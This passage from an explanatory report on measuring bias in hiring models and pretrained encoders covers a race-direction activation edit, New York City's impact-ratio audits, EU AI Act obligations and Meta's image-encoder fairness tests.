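This moves every activation to the midpoint along $u$ without changing anything at right angles to $u$. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Because the edit changed who got an interview, it is good evidence that the models were using the information along $u$. In the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, removing race from the vectors barely changed the diagnoses.

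The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of artificial prompts that stated race or signalled it through names, so the models apparently represented race similarly in both cases. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers could not try it on the three commercial models because it requires control over a model's internals.

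## What do laws and working audits require to be measured?

Unlike researchers, employers in New York City can't choose which kind of bias to measure. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how often the tool selects people from each group. The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of system but doesn't prescribe a formula. Both laws focus on finished systems with a known purpose, so auditing an encoder before anyone has built a product on it requires another method.

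### Impact ratios in New York City

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. For the recruiting firm, which accepts 30% of women and 52% of men, the ratio would be 0.58. The auditor also has to calculate ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for each of those groups split by sex. In the example, the ratio is 0.84 for Black applicants but 0.81 for Black men.

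The calculation follows the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The rule is only a rough guide, because a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it involves very few people.

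Local Law 144 sets no passing score. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require an employer to do anything specific after a bad audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Impact ratios can make a large difference look small when a tool selects nearly everyone. If it advances 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

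An auditor can calculate the ratio from decisions and group labels, without knowing who was qualified. The ratio therefore has the same weaknesses as the demographic parity gap. At the recruiting firm, even a head that made no errors would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.67, while the head that misjudged an entire minority would pass with a ratio of 1.

Sampling error makes the ratio unreliable for small groups. The lowest ratio in the rule's example is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify doing so and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

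The example's tables are also inconsistent. One shows 204 selections among 408 Hispanic applicants, an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that divides them by sex shows 172 selections among 395, which would lower the ratio to 0.84, about the same as for Black applicants. Missing data on sex can't explain the difference, because leaving out 13 people can't remove 32 selections.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews the top ten will interview no women.

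The law can apply to a tool with no trained head. The outputs listed in DCWP's rule include a ranking of applicants by how well their cover letters match the job description. A company could produce such a ranking by comparing an encoder's vectors with cosine similarity.

### Whose decisions does the auditor use?

The auditor must normally use records of real decisions. If there are too few for a statistically significant audit, test data are allowed, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where they came from. The real records can come from several employers, as long as the employer relying on the audit contributed its own or has never used the tool. DCWP doesn't require these employers to have been hiring for similar jobs.

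Pooling records from different employers can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 160 of 400 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Both | 240 of 500 | 270 of 500 | 1.13 |

The tool falls below the four-fifths threshold at each employer, but in the pooled data women have the higher selection rate because most of them applied to the employer that selects more people.

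Auditors may not infer applicants' sex or race, for example from their names. They leave out people whose group is unknown and report how many they left out. In the rule's example, they leave out 250 people, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. These include the recruitment and credit scoring systems listed in Annex III, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

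Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

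The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells or uses it under its own name. The recruiting firm would be a provider if it trained its own head on vectors it had bought. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes these requirements for providers:

- They must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take measures against any they find.
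- They must test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance to suit its purpose.
- Where appropriate, they must tell the companies that use the system how well it performs for specific groups.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for specific groups and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.

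These provisions don't specify which gap to measure or how large it may be, so one provider could report demographic parity gaps and another true-positive-rate gaps. Examining the data can also miss bias, because an encoder's vectors can contain weaker evidence about one group even when the data are balanced and correctly labelled.

Measuring these gaps requires group labels, but EU law restricts the use of personal data about race, religion, health and sexual orientation. The Digital Omnibus lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It extends this permission to companies that use these systems (deployers) and to companies that make or use other AI systems and models. A company could probably use data on race to probe an encoder if it could show that this was strictly necessary.

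The extended permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Companies must delete the data afterwards and keep other parties from accessing it, which might prevent an outside auditor from working with the data directly.

### General-purpose models and pretrained components

The maker of a general-purpose model has no single task to test. Its duties under the AI Act, which have applied since August 2025, are mostly about documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this documentation includes, where applicable, methods for detecting identifiable biases in training data. The European Commission says makers must also give documentation to companies that build on their models, so that these companies can meet their own obligations. Neither duty requires a bias score for the model itself.

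An encoder that outputs only vectors may not count as a general-purpose model, because it can't generate language, images or video. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model must be able to generate at least one of these and must have taken more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train.

The maker of an encoder could still have obligations if a customer used it in a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus requires the maker and customer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the customer needs to comply. But this requirement doesn't apply to components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. A recruiting firm that downloads a free encoder may therefore have to do all the testing itself.

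The Act also mentions pretrained components in two other provisions, which require providers to document how they used these components and to protect their systems against attackers who tamper with these components. Neither provision requires testing the components for bias.

Technical standards might eventually add more detail. The European draft standard prEN 18283 covers bias in data as well as bias caused by algorithm design, according to a German standards body's listing (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Standardised bias?* notes that the existing European documents on AI bias are technical recommendations or specifications rather than standards. One of them concerns classification and regression, so it assumes a task already exists.

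### An audit of reusable image encoders

*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta, 2022) describes an audit for image encoders whose eventual use is unknown. Two of its three tests use a trained head, and the third uses only the encoder's vectors.

#### Harmful labels

The first test checks whether a model labels people in demeaning ways. A classification head assigns labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to pictures of people. For each group, the auditor counts how often the five most likely labels include an animal, such as "ape" or "swine", or the label "prison". A label counts only if the head's confidence in it is above a threshold (0.1 in the main results). "Cat" and "dog" can be correct if someone is holding a pet, so the researchers recorded them separately in pictures of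 everyday scenes.

The audit used about 3,000 face images with self-identified gender and annotated skin tone, and about 44,000 images of people in more varied scenes, for which annotators judged gender and age. The test needs no further labels because the auditor already knows that each image shows a person. It can reveal a serious harm in an image-tagging product, but only for labels that the classification head can produce and the auditor has listed, and the only label related to crime was "prison".

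#### Objects from around the world

The second test uses Dollar Street, a collection of about 16,000 photographs of everyday objects from 289 households in 54 countries. The auditor checks whether the correct label is among the head's top five predictions. Pictures from one home tend to look alike, so the researchers averaged the results within each household and then across households. Without this step, a few heavily photographed homes could determine a region's result.

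Results differed by about 25 percentage points between low- and high-income households, and by about 20 points between Africa and Europe. The data don't separate region from income well, because they include no low-income households in Europe and only three high-income ones in Africa. The test can detect whether a model recognises some people's belongings less well, but not whether it treats the people themselves differently.

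#### Similar faces

The third test needs no trained head. The auditor takes one person's photograph and searches a database of about 24,000 faces for the pictures with the most similar vectors. The score is the share of the top results that show someone of the same gender as the person in the photograph. An encoder trained with labels on ImageNet scored about 25 percentage points higher for men than for women. One trained without labels on a billion Instagram pictures scored about 95% for men and for lighter-skinned women, but about 85% for darker-skinned women.

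Goyal and colleagues chose this test partly because training a classifier to predict gender raises ethical concerns. But an auditor could turn the search into a gender classifier by taking a majority vote among the results, so the test measures something close to what a probe measures.

It also gives higher scores for what some measures of group information count as bias. The database is about 48% female, so an encoder with no information about gender would score about 48% for women and 52% for men. A score of 95% means gender is very easy to identify from the vectors. This can be useful for a photo search, but an auditor who wants the representation to be independent of gender would see it as a problem.

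#### Conflicting results

The researchers compared four encoders with the same architecture but different training, and different encoders did best on different tests. The encoder trained without labels on Instagram did best at recognising objects from every region and income level, and at the face search. But on the more varied pictures of people, the encoders trained on Instagram were among those that produced the most harmful labels. The encoder trained with the same label-free method on ImageNet produced the fewest.

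Goyal and colleagues report larger relative improvements for low-income households when encoders were trained without labels. A larger relative improvement doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% for one group and from 75% to 85% for another, the first group's relative improvement is larger, but the gap is still 25 points.

They warn against treating the three tests as a definition of fairness. The datasets are small, so the results would become unreliable if developers optimised their models for the tests. The more recent audits of chest X-ray and speech encoders, described earlier, each use tasks from one field, so their results are more relevant to hospitals or speech products but less useful to a company that plans to use an encoder for something else.

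### Who has the data for each measure?

The measures differ in what an auditor needs to compute them:

| Measure | Group labels | Task labels | Access to vectors | Data from the deployed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| True-positive-rate gap | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe or mutual information | Yes | No | Yes | Only to apply the result to a product |
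| Association score | Word lists or example images for each group | No | Yes | No |
| Paired applications with different names | The auditor assigns them | No | No | No, but realistic applications help |

The maker of an encoder is best placed to run probes and calculate association scores because it has the vectors and can find volunteers willing to state their sex or race. It can also change the encoder if it finds a problem. However, it usually has no decisions to examine, and the impossibility results rule out a useful guarantee that covers every future population.

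The deployer has the decisions and knows who applied, but may not have reliable task labels. An employer finds out how well people do a job only if it hires them. The recruiting firm's head rejected 40% of the qualified women and only 20% of the qualified men, but the firm could not learn this by hiring the 30 women and 52 men whom the head accepted. It would learn that 24 of the women (80%) and 48 of the men (92%) were qualified, which might wrongly suggest that the head was too lenient towards women. The firm could estimate the error rates by having experts assess a random sample of rejected applicants.

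An outside auditor depends on what these companies share. Under Local Law 144, the auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the companies involved. DCWP's rule specifies which decision records the auditor must use, but doesn't require access to the vectors.

In the EU, the Digital Omnibus lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination laws obtain documentation that companies keep under the AI Act. This documentation may include only the bias metrics that the company chose. For some AI systems, the European Commission's AI Office can also order companies to provide access and can appoint independent auditors.

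Without these powers or a company's cooperation, an auditor can still send paired applications to a tool that is open to the public. If the encoder is free to download, the auditor can also probe its vectors, but this wouldn't show how a particular employer uses them.
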